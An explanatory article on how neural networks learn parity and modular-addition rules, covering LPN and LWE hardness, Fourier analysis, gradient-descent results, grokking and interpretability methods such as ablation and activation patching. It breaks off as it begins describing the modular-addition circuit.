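# How neural networks learn parity, modular and bit-level rules, and how to confirm what they learned

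## Parities, modular rules and what it means to recover one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure feeds it examples, compares its outputs with the correct labels and changes the weights to reduce the error. In most applications, nobody knows the exact rule that relates inputs to labels. For example, we have no formula for which arrangements of pixels depict a cat, so we cannot check the inner workings of a network that recognises cats against an exact rule.

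One line of research avoids this by training networks on data that an exact rule produced. The label might be the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits, or the sum of two numbers modulo a prime. It might also be the next output of a pseudo-random number generator (a short deterministic program whose output looks random), or a block from a cipher that the experimenter has weakened by removing rounds. In hardware security, the input is often a trace, a recording of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emission during encryption, and the network must infer a secret value inside the chip.

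Researchers in mechanistic interpretability and cryptographers both follow these results. Interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the algorithm a trained network runs by studying its weights and internal values, and they like these tasks because they can check their answer against a known rule. Cryptographers care because their designs rely on secrets, so a network that learns one from data is an attack. A distinguisher, which is a procedure that only tells cipher output from random data better than chance, also counts as an attack.

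### Bits, residues and two kinds of mask

XOR adds two bits and drops the carry: 0 XOR 0 = 0, 1 XOR 0 = 1, 1 XOR 1 = 0. The result is 1 exactly when the bits differ. The XOR of a longer run of bits is called its parity, and it is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1.

A parity can depend on only some of the input bits. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2018) describes each parity by a second bit string, as long as the input, with a 1 at every position that counts. We call this string the selection mask (cryptographers also say linear mask). For the input 10110, the selection mask 11010 selects positions one, two and four, where the input has 1, 0 and 1, so the parity is 0. Flipping the second input bit changes the parity to 1, but flipping the third has no effect because the mask has a 0 there.

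The Hamming weight of a string is the number of ones in it, so 10110 has Hamming weight 3. The parity of a whole string indicates whether its Hamming weight is odd. A rule is a sparse parity if its selection mask has a Hamming weight k much smaller than the input length n. Sparsity greatly reduces the number of candidates. For n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ possible selection masks, but only 161,700 have Hamming weight 3.

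The numbers 0 to p − 1 are called the residues modulo p. Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours, adding two residues and subtracting p if the total is p or more. For example, 100 + 50 equals 37 modulo 113, because 150 − 113 = 37. XOR is addition modulo 2.

"Mask" has a second meaning in hardware security. A chip's power use can leak a secret value, so designers sometimes split the value into random shares whose XOR is the secret, a defence called masking. To hide 1011, for example, the chip draws a random string, say 0110, and stores it alongside 1101, because 0110 XOR 1101 = 1011. Either share alone is uniformly random and carries no information about the secret. Unlike a selection mask, which is fixed and determines which bits enter a parity, the shares are drawn afresh at each encryption to hide a secret. The two ideas are related because recovering the secret means XORing the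 shares, which is computing a parity.

### A small network that computes parity

A small network with one hidden layer can represent a parity, whether or not training finds it. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values.

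Let s be the sum of the k bits that enter the parity. The label depends on s alone, and it goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on as s climbs. A zigzag line through those points does the job, and ReLU units are good at zigzags, because each unit adds one bend at a place of the designer's choosing:

f(s) = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3) + …

The line starts with slope 1. At s = 1 the second unit switches on and turns the slope to −1, at s = 2 the third turns it back to 1, and so on. For k = 4 the values are:

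| s | ReLU(s) | ReLU(s − 1) | ReLU(s − 2) | ReLU(s − 3) | f(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0 |

Four hidden units are enough to compute the parity of four bits, and k units are enough for k bits. The input can be much longer than k bits because the network gives the irrelevant bits zero weight.

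Published unit counts differ by one because of details in how the networks are set up. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) uses k + 1 units, with bends at 0, 1, …, k. The last unit never switches on, because the sum never exceeds k. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, also need k + 1. They write bits as +1 and −1 and allow no constant at the output, so one unit must always stay on to supply the offset. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove that k units are enough with the same ±1 bits and an output constant.

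A network large enough to represent a rule may still fail to learn it. Peri and colleagues also trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on parities of up to 17 bits. They put every possible input into the training set, so missing data cannot explain a failure. The 10-unit network could in principle solve every length up to 10 bits exactly, but training did not achieve this.

### Why a clean parity is easy for algebra

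Suppose now that the selection mask is secret and an analyst sees only inputs and labels. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in which the unknowns are the bits of the mask. With three input bits and unknown mask bits m₁, m₂, m₃, the data might be:

- input 110, label 1, so m₁ + m₂ = 1
- input 011, label 1, so m₂ + m₃ = 1
- input 111, label 0, so m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = 0

Adding the top equation to the bottom one modulo 2 cancels the doubled terms and leaves m₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives m₂ = 0 and the top one gives m₁ = 1, so the selection mask is 101.

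This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations. An input of n bits needs n independent equations, and n + 10 random examples supply them with probability above 99.9%. The work grows only polynomially with n, whether or not the parity is sparse. Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia (2026) point out in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* that when inputs are drawn uniformly at random, only one parity fits the data once there are enough examples, so two analysts with different samples will find the same mask.

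### What noise does to elimination

If a single error changes the last label in the three equations above from 0 to 1, elimination still returns a solution, m₃ = 0, m₂ = 1, m₁ = 0. The resulting mask, 010, is wrong in every position, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

Learning parity with noise (LPN) makes this into a general problem. There is a secret string s of n bits. Each example consists of a uniformly random n-bit string a and a label b, where

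b = a·s + e (mod 2).

Here a·s is the parity of the bits of a that the mask s selects, and the error bit e is 1 with a fixed probability η below one half, independently for each example. The task is to find s.

Elimination works by adding equations together, and every addition brings in more noise. Blum and colleagues give the exact rate. If s examples go into a sum (s now being a count), the summed label is correct with probability

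½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

To see why, we can represent each label by a factor of +1 if it is right and −1 if it was flipped. Each factor averages 1 − 2η. Factors of independent labels multiply, so the average for a sum of s labels is (1 − 2η)^s, which the formula converts to a probability. With n = 100 and one label in ten flipped, elimination typically adds up about fifty equations to isolate one bit of the secret. The answer is then right with probability 0.500007, and an analyst would need billions of independent repetitions to distinguish that from a coin toss.

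One can instead try to avoid the noise by picking n examples at random and hoping that all of them are clean. At n = 100 and 10% noise this is feasible, since about one selection in 38,000 is clean. At n = 1,000 the chance is roughly 2 in 10⁴⁶. Refinements of this idea, called information set decoding, are the best-known classical attacks according to *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026), but the computation they require still grows exponentially at the sizes cryptographers use. Two encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers, HQC and Classic McEliece, rely on that difficulty.

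Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a revised version of work first published in 2005, explains that the noisy data do contain the answer, because a number of equations proportional to n is enough for the true secret to satisfy more of them than any other candidate does. But nobody has a fast way to search the 2ⁿ candidates. Blum and colleagues found a method that is somewhat faster than trying them all. They collect a huge pool of examples, cut each input into blocks, and add together pairs that agree on a block, so that the block cancels to zero. Repeating this isolates a single secret bit after adding only about √n labels. Plain elimination adds a number proportional to n, which leaves much less of the signal. The running time and number of examples for Blum's method both grow as 2 to the power n/log n, which is better than 2ⁿ but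 still impractical for large n.

Learning with errors (LWE) generalizes LPN from modulus 2 to a larger modulus q. The secret s is a list of n residues, and each example is a random list a with the label b = a·s + e (mod q), where the error e is usually small, for instance −1, 0 or 1. With q = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (2, 4), a·s = 6 + 20 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, so an error of +1 makes the label 10.

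Elimination also fails on LWE, even though a noisy LWE label is close to the correct value, unlike a flipped bit. Cancelling an unknown requires multiplying whole equations by numbers up to q − 1, which multiplies their errors too. After a few steps, the errors are spread across the whole range from 0 to q − 1. Regev proved that an efficient solver for LWE, given enough noise and a large enough modulus, would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). His proof needs a modulus well above 2, so it does not cover LPN, whose hardness remains a conjecture.

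### Fourier coefficients on bits and on residues

We can also look at a hidden parity through correlation, which is closer than elimination to what a network has to work with during training. If we write each bit as a sign, +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, XOR becomes multiplication, and the parity of a set of bits is the product of their signs. The Fourier coefficient of a function f for a given selection mask is the average, over all inputs, of f(x) times the parity of the bits the mask selects. For a function with outputs ±1, this equals the share of inputs on which f and the parity agree minus the share on which they disagree. A coefficient of 1 means they always agree, −1 means they always disagree, and 0 means the parity doesn't help predict f.

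Two bits give four selection masks: 00 (whose parity is the constant +1), 10, 01 and 11. The function AND, written in signs, has coefficients ½, ½, ½ and −½ on these masks, while XOR has 0, 0, 0 and 1. The squares add up to 1 in both cases. This is Parseval's identity, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves it for functions of any number of bits. A parity has a coefficient of 1 on its own mask, so every other coefficient must be exactly zero. A guess that has nine of the ten relevant bits right therefore correlates with the labels no better than a guess with none. Noise shrinks the nonzero coefficient from 1 to 1 − 2η and leaves the rest at zero, so LPN amounts to finding the one mask with a nonzero coefficient (0.8 when η = 0.1) among 2ⁿ candidates, with no partial correlations to guide the search. This causes much of the trouble that gradient descent has with parities.

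For functions of a residue a modulo p, the waves cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) take the place of parities. The waves of frequency k complete k full cycles as a runs from 0 to p. A function's Fourier coefficient for each wave is again the average of their product, and analysts usually combine the cosine and sine coefficients at each frequency into one strength. Frequencies k and p − k give the same waves up to sign, so p = 113 leaves 56 distinct frequencies besides the constant. If a neuron's activation rises and falls 42 times as a runs through the residues, its strength is concentrated at frequency 42.

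Waves suit modular addition because they are periodic. A wave of frequency k maps the residue a to the angle 2πka/p on a circle. Adding b increases the angle by 2πkb/p, and adding p makes k complete turns, which leads back to the same point. A network that computes with angles therefore needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo p. With p = 2 and k = 1, the cosine takes only the values +1 and −1, so the sign notation for bits is the smallest case of the same construction.

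### Probes, ablation and activation patching

To find out what a trained network does with the rule, analysts examine its activations, which are the values its units take on a given input, and then alter them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's recorded activations to predict some quantity, such as the XOR of two particular input bits. High accuracy on fresh inputs shows that the activations contain the quantity in an easily readable form, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

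Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes. The part can be a unit, a weight or one frequency in the activations. In the four-bit network above, zeroing the unit ReLU(s − 3) changes the output for only one of the sixteen inputs, 1111, where f rises from 0 to 2. So a part can be essential for a few inputs even if removing it lowers average accuracy only modestly.

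Activation patching is a finer-grained test. The analyst runs the network on one input, saves some of the activations, and swaps them into a run on another input. If those activations carry the quantity the analyst thinks they do, the output should change predictably. In the same network, the input 1110 gives hidden values 3, 2, 1, 0 and output 1, while 1100 gives 2, 1, 0, 0 and output 0. Patching all the hidden values from 1100 into the run on 1110 lowers the output to 0. Patching only the third value lowers it to −1, which no real input produces. The description "the hidden layer holds the count s" predicts both outputs.

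### Three claims that need separate evidence

"The network learned the rule" can mean that the network predicts correctly, that an analyst can write the rule down, or that the network has been shown to use the rule the analyst wrote. These claims require different evidence, but people often treat one as if it established the next.

Correct predictions are evidence that a network has learned a rule only if the inputs were absent from training. A network could otherwise have memorised the answers, such as all sixteen for a four-bit parity. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) on 30% of all pairs of residues modulo 113. The networks soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. Accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after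 around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed rise known as grokking. Noisy labels make accuracy harder to interpret. If 10% of labels are flipped, a network that has found the true parity matches only about 90% of the labels, whereas one that has memorised its training set matches every training label but makes errors on new data.

Gaussian elimination recovers a rule's selection mask from clean data without a network, so a correct mask is not evidence about any network trained on the same examples. Similarly, a network designed by hand does not show how a trained one works. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives a construction that computes the parity of three bits with four hidden neurons, but notes that the networks trained for the paper do not find it.

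Even perfect prediction on every input does not show which procedure a network uses, because different procedures can compute the same function. One network could count the ones and apply a zigzag function to the count, while another could keep a separate unit for each input pattern with odd parity. Testing their answers would not tell them apart. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work which found that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

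Showing that a network uses a particular rule therefore requires intervening on its internals and testing a prediction that could have failed. Nanda and colleagues did this after they had concluded that their network added residues using waves at five frequencies. When they removed those frequencies, accuracy fell to chance; when they removed the other 95%, performance improved slightly. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for a recurrent network, a type that reads its input one step at a time. Interventions on the weights showed that high accuracy depended on the Fourier frequencies the paper's analysis had identified.

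## How gradient descent finds a hidden parity, and where it fails

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers the error on the current examples. Ordinary networks can learn sparse parities this way, even though a nearly correct mask predicts no better than chance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. A hidden unit in an untrained network computes a lopsided function that correlates slightly with many parities at once, and these small correlations are enough to reveal which bits matter.

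### What the first gradient contains

Take one ReLU unit with n inputs, written as +1 and −1, and weights w₁ to wₙ. Its output is ReLU(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Barak and colleagues start with a very simple loss, minus the label y times the output, which falls when the output is high on examples labelled +1 and low on the rest. The slope of ReLU is 1 where the weighted sum is positive and 0 where it is negative. If T(x) stands for this on-off function, the gradient on weight i, averaged over all inputs, is

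gᵢ = −average of [y · xᵢ · T(x)].

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits, and multiplying it by xᵢ gives another parity. If bit i is relevant, it cancels, because any sign times itself is 1, and leaves the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, it joins the product, which then has k + 1 bits. So the gradient on each weight is, apart from the minus sign, a Fourier coefficient of T, on k − 1 bits for a relevant weight and k + 1 bits for an irrelevant one. Coefficients on fewer bits tend to be larger, so relevant weights tend to get larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

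Suppose all the weights start out equal and n is odd. Then T is 1 when most of the inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise, so T = ½ + ½ Maj(x), where the majority function Maj returns the more common sign. The constant ½ does not affect the coefficients we need, so they are half those of the majority function, which have an exact formula.

### Five bits, two of them relevant

With n = 5 and k = 2, let the label be y = x₁x₂. The gradient on w₁ depends on the majority function's coefficient on the single bit x₂, while the gradient on w₃ depends on its coefficient on the three-bit product x₁x₂x₃.

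The single-bit coefficient is the average product of x₂ and the majority vote. When the other four bits split two against two, as they do in 6 of their 16 arrangements, x₂ decides the majority, so the product is 1. In the remaining ten arrangements, those four bits already settle the majority, and x₂ is +1 as often as −1, so the product averages zero. The coefficient is therefore 6/16 = 3/8.

For three bits, we can group the inputs by how many of the three are −1:

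| Number of −1s among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Share of inputs | x₁x₂x₃ | Average majority | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | +1 | +1 | +1/8 |
| 1 | 3/8 | −1 | +1/2 | −3/16 |
| 2 | 3/8 | +1 | −1/2 | −3/16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | −1 | −1 | +1/8 |

In the second row, for instance, the three bits add up to +1, so the majority is −1 only if both remaining bits are −1. That happens a quarter of the time, so the majority averages ¾ − ¼ = ½. The contributions add up to −1/8.

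Halving both coefficients gives 3/16 and −1/16. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in the formula. If every weight starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the two relevant weights rise to about 1.019 and the three irrelevant ones fall to about 0.994. The relevant weights move three times as far as the irrelevant ones, and an analyst could identify the hidden mask from this first step, even though a single ReLU unit cannot compute the parity. For general n and k, this ratio is (n − k)/(k − 1).

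This calculation fails when k is odd. Flipping every input flips the majority, so its coefficients on even numbers of bits are zero. If k = 3, both k − 1 and k + 1 are even, so the coefficients that make up the gradient are zero. Adding a constant to the weighted sum breaks the symmetry, and Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks needed such constants to learn parities with odd k.

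Even after training identifies the relevant bits, the network needs several hidden units to compute their parity. In the zigzag network of the previous section, these units weight the relevant bits equally and have different constants. Barak and colleagues proved that training can produce a working network for even k, starting from random weights of ±1 and a spread of constants. Their proof uses batches (the examples averaged over at each step) of about nᵏ examples, which is enough to distinguish the relevant bits from the rest after a single step.

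Randomly flipped labels weaken the gradient signal but keep its components in the same ratio. Every term in the gradient is proportional to y, so flipping each label with probability r multiplies every component by 1 − 2r on average. With one label in ten flipped, 3/16 becomes 0.15 and 1/16 becomes 0.05, so the first is still three times the second. Because random error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, training needs 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples, which is about 1.6 times as many at r = 0.1 and 2,500 times as many at r = 0.49.

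### Training runs, and why they are not random search

The calculation covers one unit at its starting point. Barak and colleagues also trained fifteen kinds of network, from single neurons with a sine activation to ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. The parities had two, three or four relevant bits out of 10, 20 or 30, and every step used fresh random examples. The experiments also varied the starting weights, the loss function and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps with at least one of the four step sizes tried. Transformers and ReLU networks with only k hidden units were more fragile and needed batches of at least 16. The transformers also needed Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size of each weight.

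On these small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The exponent also rose as n increased. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights drift during training, so later gradients no longer contain the same clean signal as the first.

Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that training does not find the right mask by random search. Random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so a few runs should finish almost at once, but none of their million runs did. Random search should also speed up in proportion to the number of hidden units, because each unit adds another chance of finding the mask. On three-bit parities, with widths of up to three million, the learning time instead levelled off, although wide networks had fewer very slow runs. The starting weights also predicted the learning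 time well, whereas the particular examples drawn afterwards made little difference.

Training runs with noisy labels rule out another explanation, that the networks carry out Gaussian elimination, because a few wrong labels would make that method fail. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units learned parities of three bits out of 50 even when 49% of the training labels were wrong, as measured by its accuracy on clean labels. It needed far more steps than it did without noise, and noisy runs with a constant step size did not always reach 100% accuracy. The networks could average out so much noise because they had an unlimited supply of fresh examples.

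### Progress while the loss is flat

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. The relevant weights were growing throughout, but they did not visibly affect the output until they stood out from the many irrelevant ones.

Barak and colleagues analysed this in an idealised network that splits the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies together one weighted sum per block. The relevant weight in each block grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. With k = 3 and all weights starting at 1, each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w², so w = 1/(1 − t). It takes half of the total time to grow from 1 to 2, and in the last tenth it climbs from 10 towards infinity. The irrelevant weights stay at 1. If each block has 10,000 bits, the relevant weights have to reach about 35 before the error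 falls even to 49%, which takes 97% of the training time.

Barak and colleagues looked for a similar build-up in the weights of ordinary networks. In plots of individual neurons, the relevant weights separated from the rest well before the loss changed. A simpler measure was the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Random errors alone would make it grow with the square root of the number of steps, while a steady push makes it grow in proportion to the number of steps. The measured curve was clearly distinct from pure noise while the loss was still flat.

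They also computed the Fourier gap directly by going through every possible input, which is feasible only for short inputs. With 15 bits and ordinary random starting weights, the gap was often comparable to that of the majority function. In a single sine neuron, the gap grew during training, which their theory does not predict. The proof covers only special starting weights and huge batches, so the evidence that ordinary training works the same way comes from measurements like these.

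### From memorising to a handful of neurons

A network can memorise a fixed training set, which it cannot do when it gets fresh examples at every step. Barak and colleagues found that with a large enough fixed set, their network generalised without much delay, and with too small a set it never did. With a set of intermediate size, it fitted the training data first and generalised much later, which is called grokking.

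In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla looked inside networks during this delay. The inputs had 40 bits, three of them relevant, and each network had 1,000 hidden ReLU units and 1,000 training examples. That is more than enough data to identify the relevant bits, since there are only 9,880 possible masks of Hamming weight 3 and about 25 clean labels would almost always single out the right one. Training included weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step. They ran the experiment with five random seeds and tested each network on 100 held-out inputs.

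To find which neurons produced the predictions, they ranked the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed them one by one, smallest first. The active subnetwork was the smallest remaining set that still gave the same prediction as the full network on every input they checked. This set was large while the network was memorising, then shrank by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped. In the five runs, it ended up with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

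Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla then traced these final neurons back through training. For most of the delay, these neurons' weights were on average no larger than those of other neurons. Shortly before the jump, they began to grow quickly while the rest decayed. The researchers also measured how often the small group alone agreed with the full network on the test inputs, with a random group of the same size as a control. The small group's agreement became complete at the jump, while that of all the other neurons together got worse. Individual neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly and then died out. The researchers describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one, and they saw the same pattern with weaker weight decay and with four relevant bits.

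The pruning shows that at least 992 of the 1,000 neurons are unnecessary for the final predictions on the inputs checked. It is less certain what the remaining neurons compute. Three bits have eight patterns, so a network could use one neuron for each pattern, and the researchers also constructed a version that needs only six. Because the counts match, they speculate that training found one of these designs. A stronger test would check which patterns activate each remaining neuron. Their claim that the growth in weights causes the takeover also rests on timing, because they did not test whether the jump would still occur with those weights held down.

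### Why the cost grows as n to the power k

The Fourier gap shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits grows. For 51 inputs and equal starting weights, the exact formula gives these values:

| Relevant bits k | Size of push on a relevant weight | Size of push on an irrelevant weight | Examples needed for the relevant push to match its random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 160 |
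| 4 | 0.0011 | 0.000073 | 380,000 |
| 6 | 0.000073 | 0.0000081 | 93 million |
| 26 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

A gradient averaged over B examples has a random error of about 0.7/√B. The last column gives the B at which this error equals the push. Reliably picking out all the relevant bits takes several times as many examples. At k = 26, where about half the bits are relevant, the two pushes differ only in direction.

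Choosing a different network or loss function does not help much, because of a limit that applies to a wide class of learners. In the statistical query model, a learner receives averages instead of individual examples. It can choose any function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1, and it receives the function's average to within a tolerance τ. Gradient descent essentially fits this model, because each gradient is an average that a finite batch makes inexact.

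The learner may learn little about the hidden mask from each answer. Any function of x and a ±1 label y can be written as a(x) + y·b(x). Only the average of y·b(x) depends on the hidden mask, and it equals the Fourier coefficient of b on that mask. By Parseval's identity, the squares of b's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² masks can have a coefficient larger than τ. For every other mask, the answer that random labels would give is within the tolerance, so the learner may receive that answer and rule out only the masks with larger coefficients. T queries can therefore rule out at most about T/τ² masks. Since the number of candidate masks grows as nᵏ for fixed k, Barak and colleagues state the bound as T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ), meaning at least some constant times nᵏ.

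With batches of B examples, τ is around 1/√B, so 1/τ² is around B. Under the bound, the number of examples processed, times a factor for the number of weights, must then be at least comparable to the number of candidate masks. There are 27,405 candidates for four relevant bits out of 30, the hardest case in Barak and colleagues' main set of runs. There are 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten bits out of 100, and 10²⁹ for fifty out of 100.

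Ordinary gradient training therefore can't learn dense parities, even when the labels are perfect. Gaussian elimination solves them easily because it works with individual equations, whose information is lost when gradients are averaged over examples. Barak and colleagues cite a theoretical exception by Abbe and Sandon, in which gradient descent learns parities using extremely accurate gradients and a network built for the purpose.

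Elimination doesn't work when labels are noisy. Cryptographers conjecture that every algorithm, whether or not it uses gradients, needs a number of steps that grows as n to some multiple of k to find a sparse parity under noise. Small problems can still be solved despite noise, as the runs with 49% wrong labels show, because three relevant bits out of 50 leave only 19,600 candidates. For a given flip rate, noise multiplies the number of examples needed by a constant. Gradient training and elimination both fail when labels are noisy and many bits are relevant.

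### Supplying the intermediate parities

Learning a parity takes far less computation if the training data include the steps of the calculation as well as the final answer. Suppose ten of 100 bits are relevant, and each example comes with the running parities x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃, and so on up to the full label. Each running parity is the previous one times one new bit, so a learner that receives the earlier running parities as extra inputs only has to find a pair of inputs at each step. There are 4,950 candidate pairs at the first step and 5,778 at the ninth, and about 48,000 across all nine. Without the intermediate labels there are 1.7 × 10¹³ candidate masks. For k relevant bits out of n, the computation is of order k·n² with the intermediate labels and nᵏ without them.

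For a unit that squares its weighted sum w·x, the gradient on weight wᵢ depends on the average of y · xᵢ · 2w·x, where y is the label. If the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄, multiplying it by any xᵢ leaves a product of three or five bits. That product has no correlation with the single bits in w·x, so the gradient is zero on every weight. If the unit is trained on the intermediate label x₁x₂ instead, the average is 2w₂ for the first weight, 2w₁ for the second, and zero for all the others, so the gradient affects only the two relevant weights.

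A deeper network can sometimes learn the intermediate steps without being given labels for them. Barak and colleagues stacked two layers of squaring units, so the network could represent a four-bit parity as a parity of two pairs. Training the first layer by itself on the final label fails for the reason just given. When they trained all the layers together, the later layers changed the gradient reaching the first one. All ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 training steps, for up to four relevant bits out of 30. They have no theory for why this works, and the problems were small enough that the general limit did not apply.

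Supervised steps have two drawbacks. At test time the network has to rely on its own intermediate answers, so errors accumulate. Nine steps that are each 99% reliable give a correct result only 91% of the time. Whoever writes the intermediate labels also has to know the hidden mask. An attacker who has only inputs and final labels cannot produce the intermediate labels, so this method makes parities easier to teach without weakening the cryptography that depends on parities.

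### Shortening the delay

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 try to make grokking on parities faster. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) starts from the fact that a layer's gradient combines independent directions with very different strengths. Training moves quickly along the strong directions and slowly along the weak ones. For a two-feature linear example with large starting weights, the paper proves that the delay before generalisation is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the variance of the weaker feature. The proposed method decomposes the gradient as G = USVᵀ and replaces it with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but sets all their strengths to 1.

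The modified training was tested on parities with two relevant bits out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. These problems have 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 candidate masks respectively, all small by the standard of the statistical query bound. The modified training generalised after a few passes through the data, while ordinary gradient descent also solved the problems but only after a long plateau. The main results for parity are accuracy curves, which do not show whether the faster network ends up with the same few neurons as a slow one.

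*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) keeps the 40-bit task and 1,000 hidden units of *A Tale of Two Circuits* and adds seven mechanisms modelled on the brain. Leon tested different combinations of these mechanisms, training 20 networks for each. The most useful mechanism, homeostasis, raises a neuron's threshold if the neuron is active too often and lowers it if the neuron is active too rarely. The next most useful keeps only the largest 35% of the incoming connections and reselects them every ten passes through the data.

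In one of the fastest combinations, the networks first reached perfect test accuracy after 17 passes on average. With every mechanism except homeostasis switched on, they took 35. The active subnetworks averaged 7 and 8 neurons in these two cases, close to the 6 to 8 found earlier, so halving the training time did not noticeably change how compact the solution was. Some combinations did produce larger subnetworks. With both homeostasis and gain modulation switched off, the average was 24 neurons. Leon measured how many neurons the network uses and how they share the work, but did not determine which function of the three bits each neuron computes.

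Another approach is to change what the network has to predict. Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, wrote the input bits and the parity label as one sequence, hid random positions and trained a small transformer to fill them in. ("Masked" refers to these hidden positions, not to selection masks or shares.) Among the k relevant bits and the label, any one is the product of the others. If exactly one of these k + 1 positions is hidden, the network can compute it from the others. Otherwise the hidden values are unpredictable, and the best output is zero.

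If the hiding probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the share of solvable cases is 1/(k + 2), or one in five for three relevant bits. Huang and Mirzasoleiman argue that the unsolvable cases are useful too, because they penalise confident outputs where no answer exists and so discourage memorising. They report that training and test accuracy rose together, without grokking. The networks also learned when every position received equal attention, so the transformer's attention mechanism is not essential. To test the network, they show it all the input bits and check the sign of its output for the hidden label, which again measures accuracy. Their explanation comes from a mathematical analysis of the loss. Each solvable case is still a parity of k visible values, so the objective gives no obvious way to stop the rule becoming harder to learn as k grows.

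### Periodic units under label noise

Another way to make parities easier to learn is to build the alternation between odd and even into the network. If a unit adds up the relevant bits (as 0s and 1s) with weight π each and takes the cosine, it outputs +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. This single unit can replace the whole zigzag network, so training only has to find the relevant bits. In *TESLA*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) used activations that are sums of sines and cosines with adjustable coefficients, in a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it on 100,000 examples of parities on 16 to 32 bits, with up to 30% of the labels flipped.

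They flipped the same share r of the evaluation labels, so even a perfect network could score only 70% at the highest noise level. A network that agrees with the true parity on a share c of the inputs scores c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r, so we can estimate c from its score. With 30% noise, the network scored 68.8% on 32 bits, which means it agreed with the true parity on about 97% of inputs. On 24 bits it scored 65.5%, which means it agreed on only 89%. Networks with common activations such as ReLU fell to about 50% accuracy as the inputs got longer. A network with a fixed sine activation computed parity perfectly on 24 bits without label noise but was at chance on 28.

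Ko and colleagues do not state clearly how many bits are relevant, and the comparison between these results and the limits above depends on that number. If all 32 bits count, only one mask is possible, and a periodic unit with equal weights already computes the answer. They also ran a version with a hidden secret and 10% noise, where accuracy stayed high up to 27 bits and then declined. There are 2,925 possible 27-bit secrets with exactly three ones, but about 134 million if any number of ones is allowed. For these parity tasks, they report accuracy but do not recover the hidden mask from the trained weights. Someone with access to the network could try to recover it by checking which inputs have weights near the value a periodic unit needs to compute parity.

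## Circuits for addition modulo a prime

Researchers have written down formulas for what a network trained on addition modulo a prime computes at each stage. For parity, they have mostly measured accuracy and counted the neurons that matter. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to report grokking, in networks trained on small datasets generated by exact rules. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm inside a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113.

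### Adding angles

The transformer reads the symbols "a", "b" and "=" and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. Its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. Let w stand for 2πk/113, where k is one of the frequencies the network uses. The algorithm has four steps:

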